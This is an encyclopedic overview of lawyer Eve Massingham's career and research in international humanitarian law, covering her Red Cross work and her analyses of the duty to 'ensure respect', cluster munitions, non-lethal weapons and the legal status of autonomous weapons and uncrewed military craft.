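# Eve Massingham: career and research in international humanitarian law

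## How did Eve Massingham become a humanitarian lawyer?

Eve Massingham is an Australian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that limit how armed forces and armed groups fight and that protect people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. As of July 2026 she works in Australian Red Cross's IHL team, according to the University of Queensland's profile *Dr Eve Massingham*. She earned a law degree, served in the Army Reserve and started out in commercial practice before entering the field. She had done Red Cross work for about ten years when she moved to a university research post in September 2019.

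### The law and the organisations

IHL, also known by its older name, the laws of war, applies to all sides once an armed conflict exists, regardless of who started it. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force in the first place. Lawyers keep the two questions apart because soldiers on the wrong side of an unlawful war would have little reason to follow the rules if they lost the protection of those rules. The Australian Red Cross handbook *International Humanitarian Law and the Responsibility to Protect* summarises IHL in two messages: do not attack people who take no part in the fighting, and do not use weapons that make no distinction between civilians and combatants or that cause unnecessary suffering.

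The core texts of international humanitarian law are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, and the Additional Protocols of 1977, which have fewer parties. Much of the law on attacks is based on the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking targets and calling off an attack that turns out to break either of the other rules.

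All four Conventions open with Common Article 1, in which states undertake to "respect and ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. Massingham wrote her doctoral thesis, *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* (2016), on this article. The duty to respect obliges a state to carry out the rules in good faith. She interprets the duty to ensure respect as obliging states outside a conflict to do something about violations by those fighting it.

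New weapons get a check of their own. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Four questions do most of the work, and Massingham puts them to cluster munitions in her thesis:

- Does a specific treaty ban or restrict the weapon?
- Does it have indiscriminate effects, striking civilians and soldiers alike?
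- Does it cause unnecessary suffering, beyond what military purposes can justify?
- Does it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

States can ban a weapon before any army has used it on the battlefield, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. But the system depends heavily on goodwill. Each state reviews its own new weapons, because a proposal for an international committee to judge them failed to win a two-thirds majority when states negotiated the protocol. Massingham observed in 2012 that only a handful of states had a procedure for these reviews.

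Massingham has worked for two kinds of Red Cross organisation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, protects and assists victims of armed conflicts and promotes IHL to governments. A National Society, such as Australian Red Cross, is an auxiliary to the public authorities of one country. Australians know Australian Red Cross mostly for disaster relief, but it also has a mandate to teach IHL to soldiers, officials, journalists and the public, which Red Cross lawyers call dissemination.

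A legal adviser's job in such an organisation is largely teaching and persuasion. Australian Red Cross' *Ensuring respect for International Humanitarian Law* profiles one adviser, Pranamie Mandalawatta, who joined in 2021. After Kabul fell that August, United Nations sanctions were keeping local aid workers from getting paid, and she pressed the Australian Government for humanitarian exemptions. She describes the job as "careful, considerate, slow and diplomatic". Other work is more routine. Australian Red Cross' *Promoting the laws of war* reports that in 2015 the organisation ran ten training courses for 218 defence personnel and made 344 follow-ups on improper use of the red cross and its sister emblems, which Australian law restricts.

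### From Duntroon to East Africa

Massingham earned a law degree with honours from Queensland University of Technology. In 2001 she graduated from Duntroon, the Australian Army's officer college in Canberra, as a member of the Queensland University Regiment, a reserve unit. She later wrote in her thesis that the officer training was "beneficial" to her work. This is easy to believe, because in her articles she often considers what a commander would choose to do as well as what the law permits.

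Her first legal job was at Freehills, a large commercial firm, and she was admitted as a lawyer in 2004. She also served as associate (legal assistant) to Justice Collier of the Federal Court of Australia. She appears to have moved into humanitarian law around 2006, because in her thesis she thanks Bev Patterson for giving her a first job in the field ten years earlier.

She also earned two master's degrees, one in international and community development from Deakin University and one in law, with distinction, from King's College London. She studied at King's as a Chevening Scholar, under a British government scheme for overseas students. By around the start of 2010, she was International Humanitarian Law Officer with Australian Red Cross, according to an author's note. The note also mentions studies in international law and in development, so she had probably finished both degrees by then.

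She spent five years in the organisation's IHL program, working for Helen Durham and Rebecca Dodd. Durham told LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, that she had a doctorate in IHL and international criminal law, and the Responsible Investment Association Australasia lists her posts as including national manager of IHL at Australian Red Cross and head of the ICRC's office in Australia. Massingham would also combine Red Cross practice with scholarship. In December 2013, with support from Australian Red Cross and the University of Queensland's law school, she attended a Geneva course on the legal review of weapons, and she later took a long leave from the organisation to finish her doctorate.

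Eve Massingham first joined the ICRC in 2016, according to its author profile of her. She was its Regional Legal Adviser for East Africa until 2018 and temporarily held the equivalent post for Southern Africa in 2019. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, she spent ten years in the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement before she moved to the university.

### Force in the name of protection

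Her first article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which the ICRC produces, was *Military intervention for humanitarian purposes*, in the 2009 volume. It deals with the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine that an international commission put forward in 2001, after outside powers had failed to stop the genocides in Rwanda and Srebrenica and NATO had acted over Kosovo without United Nations authority. Under the version that the UN World Summit adopted in 2005, every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails, other states may take collective action, with force as the last resort.

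Massingham asked whether the doctrine "advances the legality" of force for humanitarian ends, meaning whether it makes lawful anything that was unlawful before. That is a narrower question than whether the idea is a good one. The UN Charter bans force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The doctrine adds moral pressure but no new law if it only urges the Council to use its existing powers, but if it lets states act without the Council, it needs a legal basis that the Charter does not obviously supply.

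She commended the doctrine's holistic approach, since the 2001 commission had addressed prevention and rebuilding as well as military action, but she thought the proposal's legality needed further analysis. She traced how the law on humanitarian intervention evolved, drawing on the just war tradition, the Charter and two judgments of the International Court of Justice, *Corfu Channel* (1949) and *Nicaragua* (1986). She also examined what can happen when the Council is deadlocked, with the West African intervention in Sierra Leone as one example. She noted that the founding documents of African regional bodies suggest a readiness to bypass the Council.

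In its handbook, the Australian Red Cross takes a cautious position on the same question, stating that the doctrine is not legally binding and allows force only under Chapter VII of the Charter, which means with the Council's approval. The ICRC (2017) is "neither for nor against" such interventions because its principle of neutrality forbids it to judge them. Massingham, writing in her own name, was freer to take a side, and by 2012 she was defending the Charter's ban on force as "intentionally widely encompassing" and warning against new exceptions to it.

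### Weapons that are not meant to kill

That defence comes from her second article in the International Review of the Red Cross, published in its 2012 issue *New technologies and warfare*. She first presented it as a conference paper in Canberra in June 2011. In the abstract of *Conflict without casualties … a note of caution*, she accepts that non-lethal weapons may suit some battlefield situations but cautions against weakening IHL to make more room for them.

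Non-lethal weapons are designed to incapacitate people instead of killing them. They range from nets and water cannon to the Active Denial System, an American device that heats the skin painfully with a 95-gigahertz beam. The term "non-lethal" can be misleading, as in October 2002, when Russian security forces used an "incapacitating" chemical to end a siege by Chechen rebels in a Moscow theatre and about 130 of some 830 hostages died.

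The case for loosening the law has some merit. Soldiers in many modern conflicts struggle to tell fighters from civilians, and a weapon that stuns everyone would let them separate the two afterwards. Chris Mayer pointed out in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2007 that using such weapons on non-combatants might in some cases save their lives. George Fenton, an American colonel who directed the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons work, reportedly wished for magic dust that would put everybody to sleep.

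Massingham replies that IHL prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Nothing in the treaties or state practice limits the ban to lethal attacks. She adds that nobody can be sure of the effects, because a beam or gas that leaves most people unharmed may kill a particular person or damage their health for years. Commanders who think of the harm as slight will also find it easier to judge an attack proportionate. She expects the temptation to "incapacitate now" and ask questions later to be greatest where fighters mix with the population, which is where civilians most need the rule. Mayer reached a similar conclusion. He thought that precise lethal attacks on guerrillas, with due care for bystanders, best fitted the immunity of non-combatants.

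Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the problem with tranquillising them is practical. IHL protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through injury, incapacity or surrender, and obliges the other side to care for them. A tranquillised soldier is therefore protected, while one who is merely asleep is, as she puts it, "fair game". The two may look the same from a distance, so a commander might sensibly prefer an ordinary weapon.

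Massingham organises the wider debate around three positions taken from the legal scholar David Fidler. Radical change would allow force in more situations, including humanitarian intervention, on the ground that fewer people would die. Selective change would amend the law where it prevents the use of a useful weapon. Under compliance, the law prevails whenever it conflicts with the use of a weapon. Massingham rejects radical change as a slippery slope that confuses the right to go to war with the rules for fighting it. She supports compliance, which she thinks best describes what states had done in the decade since Fidler wrote, but her evidence for that description is thin. The United States sent the Active Denial System to Afghanistan and recalled it unused. She reads the recall as a sign that a crowd-control weapon has no place in battle, while admitting that nobody had given a reason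 for it.

Her treatment of human shields raises a harder problem. She suggests that non-lethal technology could be appropriate for moving civilians who surround a military target, if an attack on that target would be lawful anyway. This would surely be more humane than bombing the target, but a weapon that moves the shields acts on civilians directly, and she has just argued that no weapon may be aimed at civilians. One could answer that the military target remains the object of the attack and the effect on the shields is incidental, though that depends on what the weapon does and where it is aimed.

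She treats policing differently. She argues that citizens of democracies have in effect consented to police using force to keep order. Soldiers sometimes do police work, as the Australian-led force in East Timor did when it ran a detention facility in Dili, and non-lethal weapons may be very practical there. She reports that NATO firmly rejects any duty on commanders to use a non-lethal weapon whenever it would do the job, but she also notes predictions that the law will move towards such a duty. She criticises a European working group for recommending these weapons wherever they might save a life without adding that the attack must be lawful to begin with. She also argues that Article 36 covers non-lethal weapons, even if its drafters had deadlier ones in mind.

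### Work with Durham and the Kampala report

Her writing with Durham stayed closer to the daily concerns of the Red Cross. The University of Queensland lists three joint book chapters. The first, from 2012, is on "direct participation in hostilities", the conduct by which civilians lose their protection from attack. In the second, from 2015, they asked what states could do about war crimes besides prosecuting them, and called for a "culture of accountability" alongside the mechanics of trials. The third, from 2016, is on women and war, and appeared in a handbook co-edited by Rain Liivoja, later Massingham's co-author at the University of Queensland.

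Massingham's African posts led to her drafting the ICRC's *The Kampala Convention* in 2019, when she was a consultant and no longer a regional adviser. The report covers how African states were carrying out a treaty for people who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. Refugee law does not cover these people, because they have not crossed a border. The African Union adopted the convention in 2009, and it came into force in December 2012. In 2019 it was still the only binding regional treaty on internal displacement. The ICRC, which gave legal advice when the treaty was being drafted, says some of its rules, such as those on voluntary return and compensation, go further than earlier treaties.

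Thirty of the African Union's 55 members had joined the convention by 2019. The report credits states with new laws and coordinating bodies, and the African Union with a model law for others to copy. But it also says that conflict and other violence had left about 16.7 million people displaced within African countries, and that the number was not falling. Governments lacked good data on them and were slow to protect them and meet their needs. The report recommends that states spread knowledge of the convention, put one authority in charge of the response and give displaced people a say in it. It also recommends that outside organisations coordinate their support.

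The University of Queensland lists Angela Cotroneo, Livia Hadorn and Alexandra Ortiz as her co-authors. All three worked for the ICRC, conceived and commissioned the report, and oversaw her drafting. The ICRC takes sole responsibility for the text, so the report's judgements are the ICRC's and not necessarily hers.

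## What does she argue about the duty to "ensure respect" for the laws of war?

Massingham argues that Common Article 1 legally obliges every state, including those far from the fighting, to do what it reasonably can when others violate the laws of war. She made this argument in her 2016 doctoral thesis and then assessed Australia's record on weapons against it. Her research for the thesis ended on 17 December 2015, shortly before the ICRC published the first volume of its updated commentaries on the Conventions and revived the debate over the article. A version of the central chapter appeared in 2018, and the University of Queensland lists it under a title that calls the duty "a potential source of assistance" with cross-border humanitarian problems.

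### Good faith at home, due diligence abroad

The duty to respect the rules in good faith is the less disputed half of the article. Much of the work Massingham lists under it takes place in peacetime, including teaching the rules, passing laws to punish serious violations, protecting the red cross emblem, giving medics identity cards and planning an office to keep track of prisoners of war. The words "in all circumstances" mean that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to the enemy's conduct or the justice of its own cause. She thinks the phrase adds little, though, because other articles of the Conventions already contain the same rule.

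"Ensure respect" is harder to interpret. Massingham reads it as a duty of due diligence, meaning a state must make a proper effort but need not succeed. The standard comes from the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v Serbia*, on the duty to prevent genocide. The Court held that what a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people committing the crime, which varies with geographical distance, political links and legal position. It also warned that its ruling did not cover every treaty with a duty to prevent something, so Massingham is arguing by analogy.

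In practice, what the duty requires varies widely between states. Following two ICRC lawyers, Knut Dörmann and Jose Serralvo, she suggests that a small and distant state might satisfy it by, for example, supporting United Nations resolutions that call on the warring parties to obey the law. A state that arms or trains one side, or plans operations with it, has to do much more. Diplomatic protest and collective pressure are the usual methods, and she adds legal advice, military training and relief supplies. She rules out unilateral military action, in line with her earlier writing on humanitarian intervention.

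### Reading the treaty

Her argument follows the standard rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers other relevant rules of international law, and later practice if it establishes that the parties agree on a meaning. Drafting history can confirm the result or settle an ambiguity. Massingham finds the ordinary meaning of "ensure respect" unclear, and the parties have made no later agreement about it, so her argument has to depend on practice, related rules and drafting history.

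Her examples of practice begin in 1968, when a conference of 84 states in Tehran declared that states sometimes overlook their responsibility to ensure that others respect the Conventions. In 1977 France invoked the article against Algeria after the Polisario movement kidnapped French citizens in Mauritania. Participants in a 1993 conference on war victims pledged to act with the United Nations against serious violations, and she counts the 2011 sanctions on Libya's leaders as a more recent example. But she also reports that most official references to the article only urge the warring parties to follow the law. A few protests and declarations are limited evidence that nearly all states agree on what the words mean.

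She finds more support in related rules. International law forbids a state to knowingly help another commit a wrongful act, and it treats some obligations as owed to the whole international community. The Court had also touched on the article in *Nicaragua* (1986). According to the ILA Reporter, an Australian international law site, that case concerned a manual, issued to a non-state armed group, whose advice violated the Conventions' minimum standards for civil wars. The Court held that states must not encourage such violations. That duty to refrain is much easier to accept than a duty to stop violations by others.

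Her best authority for the wider duty is the Court's 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. The Court said that every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure compliance with it, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict". An advisory opinion does not bind states, and one of the judges, Pieter Kooijmans, questioned the reasoning in a separate opinion. He thought, among other things, that the Court had confused obligations owed to everyone with the consequences of breaching international law's most fundamental rules. Massingham cites his opinion in her footnotes but does not really answer it.

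She is less convincing when she treats the ICRC's statements as part of the legal background. The organisation appealed to all parties to the Conventions over the Iran–Iraq war in 1983, 1984 and 1989. She quotes the scholar Birgit Kessler's view that such appeals, which states did not criticise, helped create a binding duty. But an appeal by a humanitarian organisation is not a legal rule, and a government can leave one unanswered without agreeing to anything.

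### What the drafters had in mind

Massingham acknowledges that the history of the duty complicates her argument. In 1929 states agreed to respect two earlier Geneva treaties "in all circumstances", largely to make clear that the treaties still bound their parties if one country in a war had not joined. The ICRC's 1948 draft added "ensure respect", with each state giving the undertaking "in the name of their peoples". A preparatory conference in Stockholm removed the reference to peoples, and nobody recorded why.

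The delegates at the 1949 diplomatic conference hardly discussed the article. The Norwegian and American representatives spoke of applying it to the population as a whole. The French representative thought "ensure respect" meant the same as the deleted words. Only the Italian representative, Maresca, raised a concern. He said the phrase was either redundant or introduced a new concept into international law, but nobody pursued the point. The idea that outside states "may, and should" bring an offender back into compliance appeared in 1952, in an ICRC commentary.

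Frits Kalshoven went through these records in 1999 and found no sign that any government delegate had meant to promise anything about other countries' wars. He concluded that the duty towards outsiders was moral, not legal, and accused the commentators of imposing "lofty views" of their own. Massingham accepts that the source of the ICRC's authority for its 1952 statement may be unclear, and that the drafters did not necessarily foresee a duty on outside states. But she argues that the meaning of "ensure respect" has evolved since.

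As support, she points out that in 1977 states repeated the article in Additional Protocol I, on international conflicts, but left it out of Additional Protocol II, on civil wars. She reasons that if the words only concerned a government's control over its own people, they belonged in both. The inference is neat, but the records contain little about why the negotiators made either choice. States used the same wording again in a third protocol in 2005, when the ICRC had been advocating the wider reading for half a century.

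Carlo Focarelli raised a different objection in 2010. If every state must ensure that every other state complies, he argued, then a single violation anywhere puts 193 states in breach, and states do not behave as if that were so. A due diligence standard avoids this result, because a state that made a reasonable effort is not in breach, but it also makes the duty vague. Massingham admits that there is "no checklist" and answers that courts have rarely found an international obligation too vague to bind. That may be enough to make the duty legally binding, but it leaves a foreign ministry with little idea of when it has done enough.

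Kalshoven still seems to have the stronger argument about 1949, but institutions have since moved towards Massingham's view. In October 2025 the ICRC published its new commentary on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, after five years of research and consultations. Henckaerts (2025), who heads the ICRC's project to update the commentaries, presents it in *Protecting civilians in good faith* as a practical guide that draws together seven decades of practice and case law. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, the new commentary gives Article 1 an internal dimension, covering a state's own officials, forces and population, and an external one. The commentary also rejects the idea that only states taking part in the hostilities owe obligations.

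The ICRC (2025) had also told governments a month earlier that all states must ensure that others respect the law. These statements show that the ICRC has not retreated under criticism, but they are not independent confirmation of the external duty, because the ICRC has been its main advocate from the start.

### Cluster munitions

Massingham chose Australia for her case studies because it is a "middle power" with money, legal expertise and a history of leading on arms control. She could not find out how the Australian government interpreted Common Article 1. In January 2016 an army colonel told her by email that military doctrine did not list the article as a specific obligation, but that the defence force complied with it anyway. The colonel added that the duty to ensure respect extended to the government as a whole.

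Her most detailed example is cluster munitions. They scatter small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area, and the ICRC has reported credible estimates that 10 to 40 per cent have failed to explode in recent conflicts. These remain in the ground like landmines. Handicap International, a charity, reported in 2006 that civilians made up 98 per cent of the casualties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans them but exempts certain advanced weapons. The main exemption covers munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivating features.

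She first asks whether the weapons would be unlawful without that treaty, because Common Article 1 concerns the laws of war in general. Her answers to the four standard questions of weapons law are mixed:

- **Specific treaty:** the 2008 convention bans most types, but only for the states that have joined it.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** types with many submunitions, high failure rates and no guidance are unlawful by nature, while more precise types may not be.
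- **Unnecessary suffering:** the wounds are horrendous, but no worse in kind than those from ordinary shells of similar size.
- **Environmental damage:** unexploded charges can spoil land for decades, so the answer depends on the case.

From this she concludes that most cluster munitions are inherently unlawful. The conclusion depends on the second answer, in which she treats the treaty's definition as a good guide to which weapons are unlawful under the general law. She admits the negotiators may not have meant it that way. States can ban a weapon because it does too much harm in practice, even if a careful commander could use it lawfully. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, insists on separating weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from those that merely can have indiscriminate effects.

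Australia's own conduct was good. It never used cluster munitions in war or held operational stocks, and in 2009 it committed $100 million over five years to clearing explosive remnants and helping victims. Her complaint is about its allies, above all the United States, which has not joined the ban. Article 21 of the convention lets members join military operations with non-members that might use the weapons. Leaked American cables from 2008 indicate that Australia was willing to leave the negotiations unless they settled this point to its satisfaction.

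The Australian law that took effect in April 2013 applies the exception broadly. Australians working with a non-member's forces commit no offence if Australia itself does not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons and they do not expressly request them when the choice is Australia's alone. An air force commander told a parliamentary committee that Australians should not be "the first or the last in the chain of command". Another section allows visiting forces to keep cluster munitions at bases in Australia, although ministers said they would never approve foreign stockpiles.

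Massingham argues that Australia has influence over its coalition partners because its own rules make it easier or harder for them to use cluster munitions alongside Australians. In her view, Common Article 1 obliges Australia to use that influence against unlawful weapons, and Australia undermined Common Article 1 by working to keep them usable. She thinks Australia should have pressed for a change to Article 21, so that members could never operate with allies who were using cluster munitions that break the general rules.

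This is the strongest of her four cases, partly because it hardly depends on the disputed reading of Common Article 1. Helping an ally to use an unlawful weapon comes close to what the Court condemned in *Nicaragua*, and the ordinary rules on complicity may also prohibit it. Her evidence, though, is what Australia negotiated and enacted rather than its part in any particular strike. A permissive law makes unlawful help more likely, but the law is not itself unlawful help.

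### Nuclear weapons and the arms trade

Australia had reversed its position on nuclear weapons. In 1995 Gareth Evans told the International Court of Justice, on Australia's behalf, that it was illegal even to possess them. By 2013 Australia's defence policy relied on American nuclear forces to deter an attack, and campaigners reported that it had declined to join 125 other countries in a statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". Massingham argues that no lawful use can be foreseen, given recent evidence about the effects of a detonation and evidence that emergency services could not respond. She therefore argues that Australia breaches Common Article 1 when it resists a ban.

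The last step does not quite follow from her account of the duty, which lets states choose their means. Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, said that pushing for a ban would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. A government could believe that and still accept that using the weapons would be unlawful. The objection to "under any circumstances" is much harder to reconcile with what Evans had told the Court.

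Australia did almost everything Massingham could ask to support the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for the international trade in conventional weapons. It co-wrote early UN resolutions, presided over the final negotiating conference in 2013, joined in time to be a founding member and paid to help poorer states take part. The treaty restricts exports of arms that would be used to violate the laws of war, which is close to the purpose of Common Article 1. Massingham says Australia "ignored" the article because the country never mentioned it, but she also calls Australia "effectively" the article's champion. The example shows that a government can do what the duty requires for its own reasons, so it is unclear how much would change if officials cited the article more often.

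### Autonomous weapons in 2016

Massingham's fourth case covers technologies on which Australia had said little, including autonomous weapons, which she studied at length after 2019. When she wrote, weapons that choose and attack some targets by themselves already existed, but highly sophisticated machines that adapt to their surroundings did not. Australia owned a modest example of the first kind, the SMArt 155, an anti-tank shell that releases two projectiles that find their own targets and is exempt from the cluster munitions convention.

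She saw the main legal difficulty with autonomous weapons as the principle of distinction. Someone has to program a computer to decide whether a target is military or civilian, and she thought it unclear whether this could be done well enough, though she noted claims that machines might do it better than people. She also saw problems with proportionality. In her view, autonomy did not add to the suffering or environmental damage a weapon causes, since those depend on its munition. She treated remotely piloted drones separately because a human operator still makes the targeting decision. She wrote that there was "intense debate" over who answers for a war crime if the computer gets it wrong.

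In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, had called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. Massingham was more cautious, and wanted Australia to insist that the existing principles apply and to promote Article 36 reviews, which it already carried out. Her own work shows a weakness in this approach. States need not publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A review also looks at a weapon's normal use, which may be hard to define for a machine whose behaviour depends on what it encounters.

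### The book with McConnachie

Massingham says conversations with her friend and colleague Annabel McConnachie helped refine the subject of her thesis. In 2020 the two edited a seventeen-chapter book, *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law*. They said that year that scholars had studied the treaties' opening article less than one might expect, given how widely the treaties are accepted. They welcomed the "healthy debate" that had followed the ICRC's 2016 commentary.

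The book treats "respect" as settled and examines what "ensure respect" involves in particular fields. The University of Queensland's law school lists diplomacy, detention, targeting, the control of private actors and the prosecution of war crimes among them. Routledge, the publisher, lists other chapters on counter-terrorism laws, aid work, displaced people and foreign fighters. Jonathan Crowe, who had supervised her thesis, gave the historical background in *The Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols* (2020). He says the contributors consider how the requirement gives states legal obligations in specific areas of conduct. That description assumes the point Kalshoven denied, so the book is more useful to a reader who wants to know how the duty might work than to one who doubts it exists.

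In *The Disrespect Is Real Around Here* (2021), Ata Hindi called the collection "meticulous and necessary". Hindi was then a research fellow at Birzeit University in the West Bank, where what outside states owe under the Fourth Convention is a practical question. Massingham went on to apply the duty to military partners, the entertainment industry and religious actors. She also wrote *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law Well Beyond the Battlefield* (2021) with Marnie Lloydd, who had written the chapter on foreign fighters.

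## What did she research at the University of Queensland?

Massingham worked at the university's TC Beirne School of Law from September 2019 to August 2022. She studied how existing law applies to military machines that can act without a person controlling them in real time. In her most developed work there, on command, she and two colleagues concluded that an officer can command an autonomous ship or aircraft without overseeing each of its decisions, as long as it carries out what the officer intends. She also wrote about autonomous weapons, aviation rules, radio frequencies and computer networks, and the last of these papers came out in 2023.

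### The research group and its funding

She belonged to a research group called Law and the Future of War. The group's purpose is to investigate how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in national and global security, with a particular focus on autonomous military systems, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*. The group's leader, Rain Liivoja, has a special interest in the military uses of biology, according to the university's *Associate Professor Rain Liivoja*.

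The Australian Government funded the group through the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems. The researchers published their work with a disclaimer that their views did "not necessarily reflect the views of the Australian Government or any other institution". But the centre also supported projects to build autonomous technology, so it had an interest in the group's conclusions. Several of the group's papers nevertheless identify legal obstacles to that technology.

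Simon McKenzie, who had written about uncrewed vessels and the law of the sea, was her most frequent co-author in the group. They wrote about command, computer operations, criminal trials and AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Liivoja joined them on the work about command. Tim McFarland, who studied how much human intervention an autonomous attack requires, was one of her three co-authors on the legality of autonomous weapons. Dale Stephens wrote with her about outer space and about what states owe when their military partners break the laws of war. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* includes short policy briefs with most of the group's papers.

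### Are autonomous weapons already illegal?

In September 2020 Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues published *Are autonomous weapons systems prohibited?* on the funding centre's blog. They concluded that these systems are not prohibited as a class, although a particular weapon or use of one may be unlawful. They took no position on whether states should agree on a ban.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though some of them might fall under the ban on anti-personnel mines or the limits on booby traps. An autonomous weapon could also fail the general tests that apply to any weapon. These tests are based on the weapon's normal intended use, so neither a freak accident nor a far-fetched situation in which it would do no harm determines whether it is lawful. Whether an autonomous weapon passes depends on its design, so nobody can say in advance that all of them would fail.

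Most of the piece is about how people use these weapons. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on the user and the user's state, never on the machine, so the user has to be reasonably confident of what the weapon will do. Liivoja and colleagues give the example of a commander who fires a well-tested artillery round at a military target far from any civilians. If the round misfires and kills civilians, the law does not hold the commander responsible. Some autonomous weapons may be too unpredictable for anyone ever to use lawfully. Others, such as the Aegis combat system on warships, already have a good record in surroundings that their users understand.

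The paper illustrates this with a land-based weapon that finds and attacks armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. In a patrolled zone with no civilians, it would raise no legal problem. In farming country where people carry guns against predators, it would need special settings. In a crowded city with high rates of unrest and crime, using it would be legally problematic even though it had passed its Article 36 review.

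Massingham's thesis had questioned whether a computer could tell military targets from civilian ones. The 2020 piece addresses the more practical question of whether the user knows when a computer can do this. The law has never set a required level of confidence, and the piece can only suggest the standard of a reasonable military commander.

The authors are less persuasive on the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Supporters of a ban often rely on it. The authors think it has had limited relevance to weapons since states wrote the general weapons rules into the Additional Protocols of 1977. But Additional Protocol I repeats the clause, which suggests that states still saw a use for it.

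### Who commands a craft with nobody on board?

Many autonomous craft are unarmed, or steer themselves while a person fires the weapons. For these, Massingham and her colleagues looked at an older rule that a craft must be under military command to count as a warship or military aircraft. That status gives it belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy.

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list. The ship must also belong to the armed forces, carry marks of its nationality and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition goes back to efforts to separate navies from privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy trade.

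The usual reference for military aircraft is Article XIV of the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare. It requires the commander to be "duly commissioned or enlisted in the military service of the State", so the commander need not be an officer. Lawyers use the Hague Rules as a statement of customary law, although the rules are not a treaty.

Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja, in *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, a blog post from 2020, asked how much autonomy these rules allow. They saw command as a way to keep someone accountable, because a commander answers for the orders given and for those not given. The commander need not be on board, since senior commanders are nearly always somewhere else. But some link between military command and the craft's actions has to remain, and the post tests that link in three cases:

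- **Remotely controlled craft:** these pose no great difficulty, because an operator directs their movements from a distance.
- **Preprogrammed craft:** these are arguably under command too, if personnel under military discipline wrote the program and the craft does only what the program allows.
- **Self-learning craft:** these may behave in ways that nobody wrote down. The authors asked whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning, and left the question open.

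They argued more firmly that a craft so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commands it is no longer a warship or military aircraft.

They found little help in military doctrine. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark had extended their definitions of military aircraft to "preprogrammed" or "automated" craft, with no apparent limit on autonomy. The HPCR Manual, a 2013 expert restatement of the law on air and missile warfare, did much the same. None of them explained the change in any detail. Australian doctrine also described command as "a fundamentally human function that cannot be conducted by machines", which is hard to reconcile with such an open-ended definition. Five years later, in *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025) still saw a need to tell the Australian air force to stop treating "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

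Liivoja and Massingham, again with McKenzie, gave a fuller answer in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* in 2022. They used the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, as Massingham had in her thesis. The ordinary meaning of "under the command" did not settle the matter because armed forces understood the words differently, and the context and purpose of the treaties were inconclusive too. The three therefore turned to the drafting history and to what states had done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system "is fulfilling the intent of the commander".

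This reading is sensible, because human subordinates also make many decisions their commander never sees, but it is less clear how to apply it. Taken literally, it would mean that a craft is outside command whenever it malfunctions, yet nobody thinks a warship loses its status when a helmsman misunderstands an order. The test probably has to be what the commander can reasonably expect of the craft before it leaves, which is close to the standard of confidence in the piece on weapons. A self-learning craft is still hard to assess, because past tests are a weaker guide to a system that keeps changing.

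The two papers are also in some tension. In 2020 the authors warned that, without a proper debate, the states already deploying autonomous craft might settle the law by their own practice. An interpretation that relies on state practice gives those states a large say.

### The missing crew

A vessel that meets the command requirement can still fail Article 29, which also requires a crew. *Uncrewed military platforms*, an explainer the University of Queensland group produced in October 2020, called it "certainly arguable" that some of the old criteria no longer mattered as much, and expected state practice to clarify what "manned by a crew" means. *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (The Strategist, 2023) found both requirements problematic for fully autonomous vessels, but said a remotely controlled one might arguably meet them.

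*From technology to law*, which covers events up to 2025, takes a stricter view. It examines sea drones such as Ukraine's MAGURA boats, which reportedly sank three Russian vessels in 2024 and shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet in 2025. The article accepts that an officer on shore can command a drone, since no definition of command requires the commander to be in the same place. It rules out an AI system as the commanding officer because only a person can hold a commission. But it interprets "manned by a crew" as requiring people on board. On this reading, an uncrewed drone cannot be a warship, even if someone on shore controls it closely. The article proposes treating armed sea drones as weapons, much like naval mines and torpedoes, and having states review them under Article 36.

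The US Navy's legal handbook takes the opposite position, that neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be physically on board. The 2025 Newport Manual on naval warfare also states that warships may be autonomous or have a remote crew, but it classes the explosive, expendable drones of the Black Sea as weapons. Australia's naval classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems under "naval vessels", a broader category than warships.

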